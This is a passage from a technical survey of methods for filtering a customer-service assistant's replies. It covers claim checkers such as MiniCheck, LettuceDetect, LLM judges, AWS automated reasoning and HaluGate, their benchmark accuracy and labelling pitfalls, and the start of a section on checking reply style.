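2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the time limit, they might be "The shop issues every refund within a day of receiving the item" and "An issued refund reaches the card within one more day."
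3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all of these sentences, which gives a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence of a pair missing. If a further check confirms that the remaining sentences do not establish the fact, this gives an unsupported example.

The two documents are nearly identical, so a model can tell them apart only by checking every fact and combining information across sentences. The second method starts with a real document, summarises parts of it in single sentences, and then deletes sentences from the source to see which statements lose their support. This makes the training documents more realistic.

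MiniCheck should handle the 48-hour claim well because its training covers sentences with one unsupported detail. It would not show which detail is unsupported, because it returns one score for the whole sentence. It also cannot distinguish a claim the documents contradict from one they don't mention, because the team merged those two labels. Checking about 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4 at 2024 prices. MiniCheck is still weak on claims that need evidence from several documents, and it was trained only on English text.

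LettuceDetect checks an answer token by token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Kovács and Recski (2025) built it on ModernBERT, a type of model that reads a whole text at once and does not generate text. The input is the retrieved context, the question and the answer, joined by separator marks. The model estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported, and the program merges neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into a span. In the shop's second sentence, the ideal output would be the span "within 48 hours", with the words about the card left unmarked.

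Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 responses in which people had marked the unsupported spans. The responses answer questions, summarise news articles or describe businesses from structured data. The training labels left out RAGTruth's finer categories and marked each token only as supported or unsupported, so LettuceDetect, like MiniCheck, does not separate contradictions from additions. It has 150 or 396 million parameters, depending on the version, and processes 30 to 60 examples per second on one graphics processor.

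A checker trained on the original RAGTruth labels has probably learned to leave many unsupported details unmarked, because the annotators missed many spans that later annotators marked. Its training examples were also short, at 801 tokens on average and 2,632 at most, while a business application may retrieve much more text.

LettuceDetect has since gained support for seven languages and versions built on smaller models. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic, using data marked by a language model rather than by people. The model writes false answers to questions about known passages and labels the false tokens. An operator could produce training data from its own documents in the same way, but the invented errors may differ from those its assistant makes.

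### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the evidence, the claim and a definition of each label, and returns a verdict. It needs no training, and an operator can change the criterion by editing the prompt. Because the prompt sets the criterion, its wording is important, as the tests by Valjakka and colleagues showed.

The judge can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. If it answers immediately, it returns a single word, and the filter can use the probability the judge assigned to that word as a score. If it reasons first, it might write that the refund rule mentions the card but gives no time, that the 30 days apply to returns, and that the 48 hours therefore have no source, before it answers "not mentioned".

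Written reasoning should help most when a verdict takes several steps. To check "you have until 2 April", the judge has to find the delivery date, add 30 days and compare the result. The other methods described so far have no explicit way to do this. But the judge generates its reasoning token by token, so a few hundred extra tokens can turn a short delay into several seconds. The verdict's probability also tends to be close to 0 or 1, because the judge has just written an argument for it. That makes it harder to adjust the filter by moving a threshold.

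vLLM, a project that makes open-source software for running language models, puts the delay for a GPT-4 judge at two to five seconds and the cost at one to three cents per request. At that price, a shop with 10,000 replies a day would pay $100 to $300 daily. A judge on the operator's own hardware takes half a second to two seconds by the same account. These figures come from developers promoting a faster alternative, and GPT-4 is an old model, so they are only a rough guide.

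The cost of checking depends as much on the number of calls as on the price of each. *MiniCheck* gives the example of 110- to 150-word biographies that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls per biography. A judge that reads all the evidence and claims in one call is much cheaper but has more opportunities to overlook something.

A judge may wrongly accept the 48-hour sentence because most of it is correct, or because two days is a normal time for a refund. vLLM also lists a preference for longer answers, a preference for text in the judge's own style, and inconsistent verdicts on the same input. The style preference is a concern when the same model writes and checks the responses. Splitting the response into short claims should reduce the effect of length.

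### Translating policies into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a check that uses formal logic for part of the work. An operator uploads a policy document, and language models convert it into variables and rules. For the shop, the variables might record whether an item is a gift card, how many days have passed since delivery, and whether the customer can return the item. Two of the rules would then be:

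- `(=> isGiftCard (not returnable))`
- `(=> (and (not isGiftCard) (<= daysSinceDelivery 30)) returnable)`

The arrow means "if … then". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two steps for each response. First, several language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and claims that use the policy's variables. Then a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the translation with the rules. The main results are:

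- **VALID**: given the premises, the rules make the claim true. "You can return the kettle" is valid if the kettle arrived 30 days ago or less.
- **INVALID**: the rules make the claim false, as with "Gift cards can be returned too."
- **SATISFIABLE**: the rules allow the claim to be either true or false.

Other results cover premises that conflict with each other or with the rules, translations the models disagree on, and inputs too complex to process.

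The solver can check the 48-hour claim only if the operator has defined a variable for the refund time. If the variable exists but no rule restricts it, the result is SATISFIABLE, the logical equivalent of "not mentioned", and a filter that stops only INVALID responses would let the promise through. If no variable exists, the translation leaves the claim out. The part of the sentence about the card might still be VALID, and an application that uses only that result would send the whole sentence. AWS returns the untranslated text with the findings and advises treating it as a warning, so the operator has to make sure the application reads it.

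The solver proves only that the translated claim follows from the translated rules, and both translations can be wrong. When the models convert the document, they may drop an exception or misread a condition. AWS supplies a report that links each rule to sentences in the source, so that someone who knows the policy can check it. When the models convert a response, the result depends heavily on how the operator has described each variable. For example, if a customer writes that her kettle came "six weeks ago", the models must convert this to a value of 42 days, and they may not do so if the variable's description is vague.

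AWS measures confidence in a translation by the share of models that agree on it, and the operator sets how much agreement is enough. Agreement is useful evidence, but several models can produce the same wrong translation. Errors can also come from the premises. In AWS's example, a student says that he may hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check might find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

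AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow the rules, but AWS's documentation warns that the translation step may contain errors. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is a best-case figure, and it does not show how many wrong responses get through.

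The method works best for rules with many interacting conditions, such as eligibility for a loan or parental leave, where a language model might miss an exception. It is a poor fit for a knowledge base of loosely written help pages. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service accepts documents of up to 50,000 characters, works only in English, and needs the complete response before it can start. AWS charges for each request, and the delay grows with the number of variables. The service reports its findings and leaves it to the application to block or rewrite the response.

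### Measuring uncertainty or reliance on the context

Some methods for detecting hallucinations do not compare claims with documents. The best known, SelfCheckGPT, asks the model the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree, on the assumption that invented details vary more between answers than learned facts do. If five answers gave refund times of 48 hours, three days, a week, 24 hours and ten days, the filter would flag the refund time. A simpler method flags passages where the model assigned low probabilities to its own words.

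Token probabilities and agreement across five sampled answers both measure the model's uncertainty, not whether the knowledge base supports a claim. If the training data contains many examples of shops promising refunds within 48 hours, the model may give that figure with high probability in all five answers. The claim would pass even though the knowledge base contains nothing about it. Conversely, a model may be unsure about an unusual policy that it has copied correctly. Generating five answers also takes about five times as much computation as generating one.

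Other methods use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Yeh and colleagues' method compares a model's reliance on the documents with its reliance on memory. It needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not allow. Two newer methods avoid this requirement by running the finished response through a second, open model.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs the open model twice on the same question and answer, once with the retrieved documents and once without. For each token i of the answer, it takes the difference between the two sets of activations, Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with) − hᵢ(without). A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then uses this difference to distinguish supported tokens from unsupported ones. Because the documents contain no refund time, they should change the activations for "48 hours"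 very little.

The difference can also be small for a supported token. If the answer states the 30-day rule and then works out a deadline from it, the deadline depends on the earlier words of the answer and only indirectly on the documents. A filter based on Δhᵢ alone might flag the deadline as unsupported. Furumai and colleagues therefore also compute how much the documents influence each token through the preceding ones, and add this to the classifier's input.

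*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) computes 18 signals from a single pass through a small model. The most important is how much of each model part's attention falls on the source document while the model processes the answer. On a benchmark with longer documents, six to nine of the signals, depending on the model, reversed direction, so values that had indicated an error now indicated a sound answer. This suggests that many of the signals accompany unsupported text only under particular conditions.

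A model can rely on a document that does not support its claim. An assistant that wrongly says gift cards can be returned may well have relied on the general returns rule and overlooked the exception for gift cards. A model may also already know a fact that is in the documents, so that they barely affect its answer even though they support it. Measuring reliance can therefore add evidence to a verdict, but it cannot identify a sentence that establishes the claim.

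### HaluGate as a complete pipeline

HaluGate, which the vLLM project built for its request-routing software, combines several of these methods in three stages. It compares responses with the results of tool calls or with context supplied in the request. In the developers' example, a lookup shows that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

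1. **Gate.** A small classifier reads the user's request and decides whether the answer needs a factual check. Requests for poems, code or opinions skip the remaining stages. This takes about 12 milliseconds.
2. **Detection.** A token classifier modelled on LettuceDetect reads the context, the question and the answer. It marks each answer token with an error probability of at least 0.8, a stricter default than LettuceDetect's 0.5, and merges neighbouring tokens into spans such as "1950" and "500 meters".
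3. **Explanation.** An entailment model compares each span with the context. If the context contradicts the span, HaluGate reports an error of high severity. If the context neither supports nor contradicts it, the span counts as unverifiable and gets medium severity. If the context entails it, HaluGate drops the flag as a false positive.

In the shop example, the gate should classify the customer's question about returns as factual and let it through. The detector should mark "within 48 hours" and the sentence about gift cards. The entailment model should then label the 48-hour deadline unverifiable and the gift-card sentence a contradiction, so the operator could treat the two differently.

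Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, give the expected cost per request as

E[cost] = C_gate + p · (C_detect + k · C_explain),

where p is the share of requests that need a check and k is the average number of marked spans. They report that the gate lets 40% to 60% of requests skip the check. vLLM's earlier account gives about 35% and claims an "efficiency gain" of 72.2%, which does not follow from this formula. If 35% of requests skip the later stages, the saving cannot exceed 35%. For a shop's assistant it would be smaller still, since nearly every question concerns a policy, a product or an order.

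The delay depends mainly on the length of the context. The developers report about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 milliseconds for 16,000, or roughly 20 milliseconds for each additional 1,000 tokens. They also report 76 to 162 milliseconds for the whole pipeline, which must refer to shorter contexts. These delays are small compared with the several seconds that a long response takes to generate, and the models run on ordinary processors. The timings don't measure accuracy on long contexts. The standard ModernBERT accepts at most 8,192 tokens, so a context of 16,000 requires a different base model or several passes.

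Each stage can make errors that the next cannot correct. The gate receives only the request, so it may classify "write a cheerful note to my sister about how returns work" as creative writing and let an invented deadline through unchecked. The detector on its own reaches an F1 of 59% on unsupported tokens, and its developers report that it misses nearly half of them and that a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment step, which the developers describe as the remedy, examines only the spans that the detector has marked, so it can remove false flags and sort the rest but cannot find the errors that the detector missed.

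The entailment step can also remove a correct flag because it receives only the marked span, which is often a fragment of the sentence. If the shop's context also contains the line "We deliver within 48 hours", the fragment "within 48 hours" looks supported, and HaluGate would discard the flag on the refund promise. Passing the full claim to the entailment model, with the marked words highlighted, should avoid this with little extra computation.

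The developers also tried to replace the last two stages with a single model that labels each token as supported, contradicted, fabricated and so on. It reached an F1 of only 21.7%, so HaluGate first flags suspicious words and then classifies the problem with each.

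## How accurate the claim checkers are

HaluGate's detector misses nearly half of the unsupported tokens in its developers' own test. Published results for other checkers range from much better to much worse, and the differences often depend more on the test than on the checker. For example, one fine-tuned model reaches an F1 of 0.996 on one benchmark and 0.663 on another.

### Reading an F1 score

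Most comparisons report F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Whether an F1 score is good depends on the base rate b, the share of responses that contain a violation. A filter that flags every response has a recall of 1 and a precision of b, so its F1 is 2b ÷ (1 + b). That is 0.52 at a base rate of 35% and 0.18 at 10%. An F1 of 0.69 is a modest gain over flagging everything at the 35% rate and a large gain at the 10% rate.

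F1 also conceals the false-positive rate, which an operator usually wants to know first. It can be recovered from the other figures:

false-positive rate = b · R · (1/P − 1) ÷ (1 − b).

A checker with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.82, at a base rate of 35%, flags about 29% of acceptable responses.

### Prompted judges and trained detectors

SHAM-Bench (Huang and Lane, October 2026) is the broadest of the recent comparisons. It tests seven detection methods on 6,461 examples from six tasks: answering questions with a supplied context, answering questions without one, describing structured data, writing biographies, summarising and translating. The overall score is the unweighted average across the six tasks. The table gives sentence-level F1 for all seven methods, with three of the tasks shown separately.

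| Method | All six tasks | Questions with context | Text from data | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge, with reasoning | 0.691 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.784 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.638 | 0.842 | 0.717 | 0.342 |
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.638 | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.533 |
| MiniCheck (7B version) | 0.632 | 0.466 | 0.492 | 0.777 |
| AlignScore | 0.595 | 0.492 | 0.290 | 0.745 |
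| FAVA | 0.540 | 0.701 | 0.268 | 0.435 |
| PsiloQA | 0.484 | 0.094 | 0.214 | 0.754 |

GPT-5-mini has the best average and varies least between tasks. LettuceDetect and the Llama 2 model clearly beat it on questions with context and on text generated from data, but all the examples for those two tasks come from RAGTruth, the dataset both detectors were trained on. SHAM-Bench takes its summaries from three datasets, which allows a comparison outside RAGTruth. The Llama 2 model scores 0.845 on RAGTruth's summaries, 0.566 on a second set and 0.349 on a third, while GPT-5-mini scores 0.569, 0.885 and 0.493.

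Huang and Lane trace much of this to the share of errors in the training data. RAGTruth's summaries contain few marked errors, and the model trained on them flags too little when errors are common. The model trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of training examples contain errors, flags far too much when errors are rare, which is why it scores 0.094 on RAGTruth's questions.

Answering questions from a supplied context is the task closest to what the shop's assistant does. Trained detectors lead on this task by more than 20 points, but only on data like their training data. Their results on the other summary sets suggest that the lead would shrink or disappear on the shop's replies.

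The lead on RAGTruth's questions is also hard to interpret because of how the scores are averaged. Huang and Lane appear to compute F1 for each response and then average the results. A response with no marked errors would then score 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. Chen and colleagues' results on RAGTruth's question-answering test imply that about 18% of its responses contain a marked error. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore score about 0.82, only slightly below LettuceDetect's 0.842.

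By the same reasoning, GPT-5-mini's 0.610 must come largely from flags on responses that the annotators left unmarked. Some of those flags are probably right. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels with a more careful second annotation, which found errors in 676 previously unmarked responses. Of the newly marked spans, 39% were generalisations that went beyond the source and 25% were errors of number or logic. In one case, the source gave a total of 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". A judge that flags this error scores lower under the original labels.

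Reasoning before the verdict reduced false flags. On responses without marked errors, the small open model Qwen3-4B averaged 0.13 on exact spans when it answered immediately and 0.67 when it reasoned first. If the averaging works as described, it wrongly flagged about 87% of these responses without reasoning and 33% with it. Its overall F1 by sentence rose from 0.504 to 0.631, while GPT-5-mini's rose less, from 0.641 to 0.691. An automatic search for a better prompt then raised GPT-5-mini's to 0.705 but did not improve its score on exact spans, perhaps because the search used only five examples from each dataset and task.

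GPT-5-mini missed a quarter of the human-marked spans entirely. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify these misses, and it attributed 64% to labelling errors. Most of the rest were subtle, with 14% overgeneralising from the source and 11% adding an unsupported detail. If GPT-5.4 is right, GPT-5-mini's real recall on these spans is closer to 89% than 75%. But no person checked the classification, and the labelling-error category was wide enough to include acceptable paraphrases and stray fragments. The two models also come from the same developer and may misread a passage in the same way. Finally, GPT-5.4 classified only the misses. Some of the spans that GPT-5-mini found may be mislabelled too, and removing those would lower its recall again.

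### Invented errors and natural ones

A benchmark needs responses that contain errors. Researchers can prompt a language model to write false answers, or they can collect ordinary answers and pay people to find the mistakes, which is more expensive. The false answers in HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, were generated by GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues ran the same methods on both kinds of data, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

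| Method (F1 by response) | HaluEval, invented | RAGTruth, natural | Dolly, natural | TRIVIA+, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each benchmark | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT, sampling from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |

No method reached 0.7 on natural errors. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B's near-perfect result on HaluEval is suspicious. A model told to write a false answer sometimes fails to, so some of the labels must be wrong, and a detector that really checked the facts would disagree with them. Mistral 7B more likely learned to recognise how the false answers were written. Chen and colleagues' map of the responses' embeddings supports this explanation, because HaluEval's false answers sit apart from the true ones while natural errors are mixed in among sound answers.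 The untrained judge could not have learned these differences in writing, and its score was only modestly higher on invented errors than on natural ones compared with the fine-tuned model's.

About 35% of TRIVIA+ answers contain a violation, compared with half of HaluEval's. The 35% share is artificial because the team selected questions on which a commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The Claude judge caught 82% of the violations and, by the formula above, wrongly flagged about 29% of the acceptable answers. On RAGTruth's questions, it caught 86% and wrongly flagged about 21%.

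Long reference texts made every method worse. The judge's F1 was 0.712 on TRIVIA+ articles under 1,000 characters and 0.621 on those over 5,000. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504. If violations are about as common among the long articles as in the whole set, 0.504 is no better than flagging everything. If they are rarer there, part of each drop comes from the base rate rather than the detector. ReDeEP, a method that uses a model's internal attention, could not process 14% to 22% of the responses because their contexts were too long.

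A page of shop policy easily exceeds 5,000 characters, and a RAG application usually retrieves several passages. Checking each claim against one short passage at a time should help, as long as the passage with the exception is among those checked.

### Similarity scores and repeated sampling

Sinha measured how often embedding similarity, combined with two related scores, raises false alarms. The test set the threshold so that the filter would catch 95% of the false responses. It then counted how many faithful responses the filter flagged:

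- none on questions whose false answers came from other questions;
- 50% on biographies written by GPT-3;
- 88% on RAGTruth;
- 100% on HaluEval.

Embedding similarity alone also flagged every faithful answer on HaluEval, and so did OpenAI's larger embedding model. An imitation of Goswami and Kurra's entailment ensemble did better, flagging 57% of them.

GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge with no reasoning, flagged only 7% of the faithful HaluEval answers, but it caught just 67% of the false ones, so its 7% can't be fairly compared with the similarity filter's 100%. Sinha estimates that if the similarity filter's threshold were loosened until it also caught about 67% of the false answers, it would still flag about 78% of the faithful ones. The similarity score was therefore worse than chance on this dataset, because a filter that caught 67% of the false answers by flagging at random would flag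 only 67% of the faithful ones.

The paper calls the judge GPT-4 in places and states that the similarity filter never flagged fewer than 90% of faithful answers, which contradicts its own estimate of 78%. It also describes HaluEval's errors as real, although a model was instructed to write them. Embedding similarity still performed badly when the errors were natural, doing almost as poorly on RAGTruth. That result rests on only 65 faithful responses, so the true rate of flagging faithful responses is somewhere between 77% and 95%. The judge's 7% comes from about 100 answers, with a range of 3% to 14%.

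How readily a judge flags answers also depends a lot on the model and the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 87% of the false answers and flagged about 24% of the correct ones. Its accuracy was 81.5%, against 80% for GPT-4o-mini, and the two judges differed mainly in how readily they flagged answers.

Sampling several answers and looking for disagreement fails on a different set of errors, those that a model repeats. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each question three times, without giving them documents. When asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays, one model answered baseball all three times. Disagreement separated wrong answers that varied between samples from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For wrong answers that a model repeated, the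 AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, which is about chance or worse.

Darshan and colleagues note that some of that gap is built in, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a detector that measures agreement. When they repeated the test with two measures of variation that do not reuse the sorting rule, a smaller gap of 0.08 to 0.29 remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and dataset.

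### Labels written by a language model

Human labels are expensive, so many developers have a language model label the test data. This works badly when the checker under test is a similar model. Suppose the labelling model wrongly records the 48-hour refund as supported. A judge built on the same model will probably accept it too, and the test counts this as a correct verdict. Shared mistakes like this make the checker look more accurate than it is.

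Chen and colleagues used TRIVIA+ to compare a judge's scores against human labels with its scores against machine labels. The machine labels came from a commercial language model and matched the human ones 74.9% of the time. They don't name the model, but it was probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because their Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge has the same accuracy and they leave that judge out of this comparison. A judge with three extra examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.692 and an accuracy of 73.8% against the human labels, and an F1 of 0.929 and an accuracy of 93.0% against the machine labels.

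The figures show roughly how many mistakes the two had in common. The labeller is wrong on 25.1% of answers and the judge on 26.2%. Let x be the percentage on which both are wrong. Because there are only two possible labels, labeller and judge disagree exactly when one of them alone is wrong, so

(25.1 − x) + (26.2 − x) = 7.0,

which gives x ≈ 22. About 22 of the judge's 26 points of error therefore vanish when the machine supplies the labels. If the two had erred independently, they would have agreed on only about 62% of answers.

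The effect can also change which method looks best. The judge with examples leads the fine-tuned Mistral model by 3 points of F1 against human labels and by 22 against machine labels. When the team flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the judge's F1 fell to 0.613, so random labelling errors do not inflate a judge's score in this way.

A checker's measured accuracy depends on what kind of errors the labelling model makes, as well as how many. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with responses from three more models and uses Qwen2.5-32B to mark the errors. A review of a sample found that Qwen2.5-32B mostly erred by marking too much and rarely missed a clear error. A checker that is too strict in the same way would seem more precise on this data than it is.

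### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Human labels can also distort a ranking. The order of the checkers changed when Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items in their collection from 14 benchmarks and removed the ambiguous ones. They scored the checkers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Checker | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous items only |
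|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck (7B version) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth among nine checkers, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues conclude that the bad items had distorted the ranking. They suspect that scores on ambiguous items are low because the benchmarks treat such cases differently.

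The way the team found these items probably explains more. Guessing would score around 50 on most sets of this kind, so a score of 9.4 means that o1 disagreed with the recorded labels almost every time. An item reached human review only if at least one of four large language models disputed its label and three model judges approved the reasoning. The ambiguous set therefore consists of items whose labels language models tend to reject. Similarly, people corrected wrong labels only where a language model had objected, so they did not review mistakes that all four models shared with the annotators. The team kept those four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are likely to read a passage much as they do. Cleaning of this kind removes real errors, but it also favours large language models over a small trained checker.

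Two other results depend less on the cleaning. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 12 of 13 checkers, and o1 with examples had the best overall score, 88.7. MiniCheck was weak mainly on claims that take several steps to check. It scored 82.0 against o1's 85.4 on a collection of general benchmarks, but 59.3 against 75.1 on CoverBench, which includes tables and structured data. Working out a return deadline from an order record is a small multi-step problem of this kind.

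Seo and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter checker on ordinary entailment data and 25,200 synthetic examples that require facts from several documents. This raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0. This checker's accuracy, unlike that of the prompted models in SHAM-Bench, did not change when it wrote out its reasoning. It may have learned the reasoning steps in training, when it saw both reasoning and direct answers.

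### Newer judges

Several of these results involve older judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024. The newest judges with detailed published results are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which Valjakka and colleagues tested on short answers. More capable models have appeared since.

With the prompt worded for factual correctness, GPT-5.4 caught 88% of the errors and flagged 15% of the sound answers. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 86% and flagged 11%. GPT-5-mini, a much cheaper model, caught 84% and flagged 12%. Small open models did worse, in different ways. Llama 3 8B, for example, flagged only 5% of the sound answers but missed 65% of the errors.

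This criterion allowed the judges to use world knowledge. A filter's judge must rely only on the documents, and a model with more world knowledge is not automatically better at this.

Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence on checking claims against documents. In *SIRIN*, they compared GPT-5.4-mini, used as a judge and given no examples, with Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on labelled data. On RAGTruth, the fine-tuned model had the higher F1 on questions (0.714 to 0.600), summaries (0.716 to 0.573) and text generated from data (0.910 to 0.862). Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 0.439 on the questions.

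GPT-5.4-mini did no better on RAGTruth's questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.617. The two tests used different prompts and thresholds, and a "mini" model is not its developer's best. But a ceiling near 0.6 would also be expected if the labels omit many real errors, because each unlabeled error a judge finds lowers its measured precision. The fine-tuned model can learn which errors the annotators tended to leave unmarked.

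*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that other artefacts in RAGTruth may correlate with its labels. A trained detector could learn these patterns, which would not help it on new data. Like the detectors in SHAM-Bench, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B would have to keep its lead on unfamiliar data before an operator could rely on it.

The next table compares the prompted judges. The rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are calculated from its published precision, recall and accuracy, and those in the last three rows from error counts.

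| Judge | Test | Errors caught | Sound responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | HaluEval, Sinha | 67% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HaluEval, Chen and colleagues | 87% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RAGTruth questions, Chen and colleagues | 86% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues | 82% | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | Short answers, Valjakka and colleagues | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | Short answers, Valjakka and colleagues | 88% | 15% |
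| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short answers, Valjakka and colleagues | 86% | 11% |

The lower false-positive rates in the last three rows may be due to better models, easier material or the different criterion, and these studies don't separate their effects. A test of current judges on long business documents, with careful human labels, would be much more useful to someone building a filter.

### Commercial tools

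Cloud providers sell ready-made checks, but independent tests of them are scarce. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* covers seven tools, but the company was testing its own product on its own benchmark. The benchmark, PlaceboBench, contains 483 answers from seven language models to 69 questions from healthcare professionals, along with official European documents on medicines. People marked the errors in the answers.

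Blue Guardrails' own tool judged 94.4% of the answers correctly. The six rival tools ranged from 53.6% for Vectara's model to 62.3% for AWS Bedrock Guardrails. Blue Guardrails notes that flagging every answer would be right about 45% of the time, so flagging none would be right about 55% of the time, slightly better than Vectara's result.

Such low scores are plausible for long technical documents, given how far other checkers' scores fell on long contexts. The size of the company's lead is harder to accept. Whoever writes a benchmark's annotation rules knows best what counts as an error, and can build or prompt a tool to match. RAGAS, an open-source tool, scored only 62.0% with GPT-5.2 as its judge, which suggests that a mismatch over what counts as an error, or the way the tool prompts the model, lowered its score more than the model's ability did. The conditions also differed between tools.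 Azure's service cannot accept contexts of more than 55,000 characters, so its result covers only 294 of the answers. For tools that return a score, the company chose the threshold that gave the best F1, which may not give the best accuracy.

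## Measuring whether a response fits the expected style

A perfect claim checker would pass the shop's second reply, which calls the customer "genius", because every statement in it about the policy is correct. To block that reply, the filter has to measure style separately. The shop already has documents to check claims against, but it has to build its own reference for style. The main difficulty is keeping that reference from reflecting anything besides style, especially the topics of the replies.

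### Separating style from topic and quality

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), drawing on the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad, divides what most people call style into register, which varies with the situation; genre, which varies with the format of the text; and other habits of vocabulary and grammar. An operator usually cares about all of these, along with tone, length, formatting and persona (the character the assistant presents to users).

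A rating guide in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) has raters read two messages aloud and judge whether the same person could have written both in the same mood. If so, the pair gets a high score even when the content differs or one message is longer. A separate rule can limit length if needed.

Automatic measures confuse style with topic much more easily than people do. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell two English translations of the Bible apart, using different passages from each. It was right 94.9% of the time when the test passages also differed between translations. When the test used the same passages from both, leaving only the wording to distinguish them, accuracy fell to 55.3%, against 50% for guessing. A second classifier, trained on passages that both translations shared, scored about 87%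 in either test. An operator would create the first classifier's problem by training on approved replies about returns and rejected replies about late parcels. Collecting good and bad versions of the same reply avoids this.

Style is also separate from quality. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to find an embassy on a map with help from either a friendly or a direct chatbot. Users of the friendly chatbot were more satisfied, and more of them found the embassy. But a third group, given plain written instructions and no chatbot, did best. The friendly chatbot also added remarks about landmarks, so the experiment did not vary style alone.

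### Building a profile from approved responses

Adjectives are a weak way to specify a style. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) surveyed 340 agents with a specified style and found 461 different descriptive terms, three-quarters of which appeared in only one paper. For about half of the agents, a single term such as "friendly" defined the whole style.

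To build a style profile instead, the shop would collect responses whose style its staff have approved, sort them by situation, and record the average and spread of each feature, such as length. It would also set aside some approved responses to check later how many the filter flags.

Sorting replies by situation matters because apologies and instructions should differ. Suppose half of the shop's approved replies are apologies averaging 40 words (standard deviation 10) and half are instructions averaging 160 words (standard deviation 20). Together they average 100 words, with a standard deviation of about 62. A 100-word apology would match the pooled average exactly, even though it is six standard deviations above the average for apologies.

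Splitting requires enough examples of each situation. With eight features, each profile needs estimates of eight averages, eight standard deviations and 28 correlations, and a few dozen replies are too few to estimate these accurately. The filter must also identify the situation before it can choose a profile. If it classifies a complaint as a routine question, it will flag a suitable apology.

### Fixed rules

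The simplest style check is a list of rules: between 20 and 120 words, no emoji, no headings, and no banned words. A program can apply these rules almost instantly, and anyone can verify why a response was flagged. Rules suit absolute requirements, such as a ban on swearing.

Word lists handle tone badly because the same words can serve different purposes. The insulting reply passes unless "genius" is on the banned list, and if it is, the filter also blocks a polite reply about a kettle with "genius" in its name. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) counts a response as conciliatory if it contains any of a list of phrases, including "sorry", "happy to help" and "that sounds". This rule would count a response containing "a kettle that sounds an alarm" as conciliatory. Such errors may average out in a study of many responses, but a filter has to judge each response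 individually.

### Counted features

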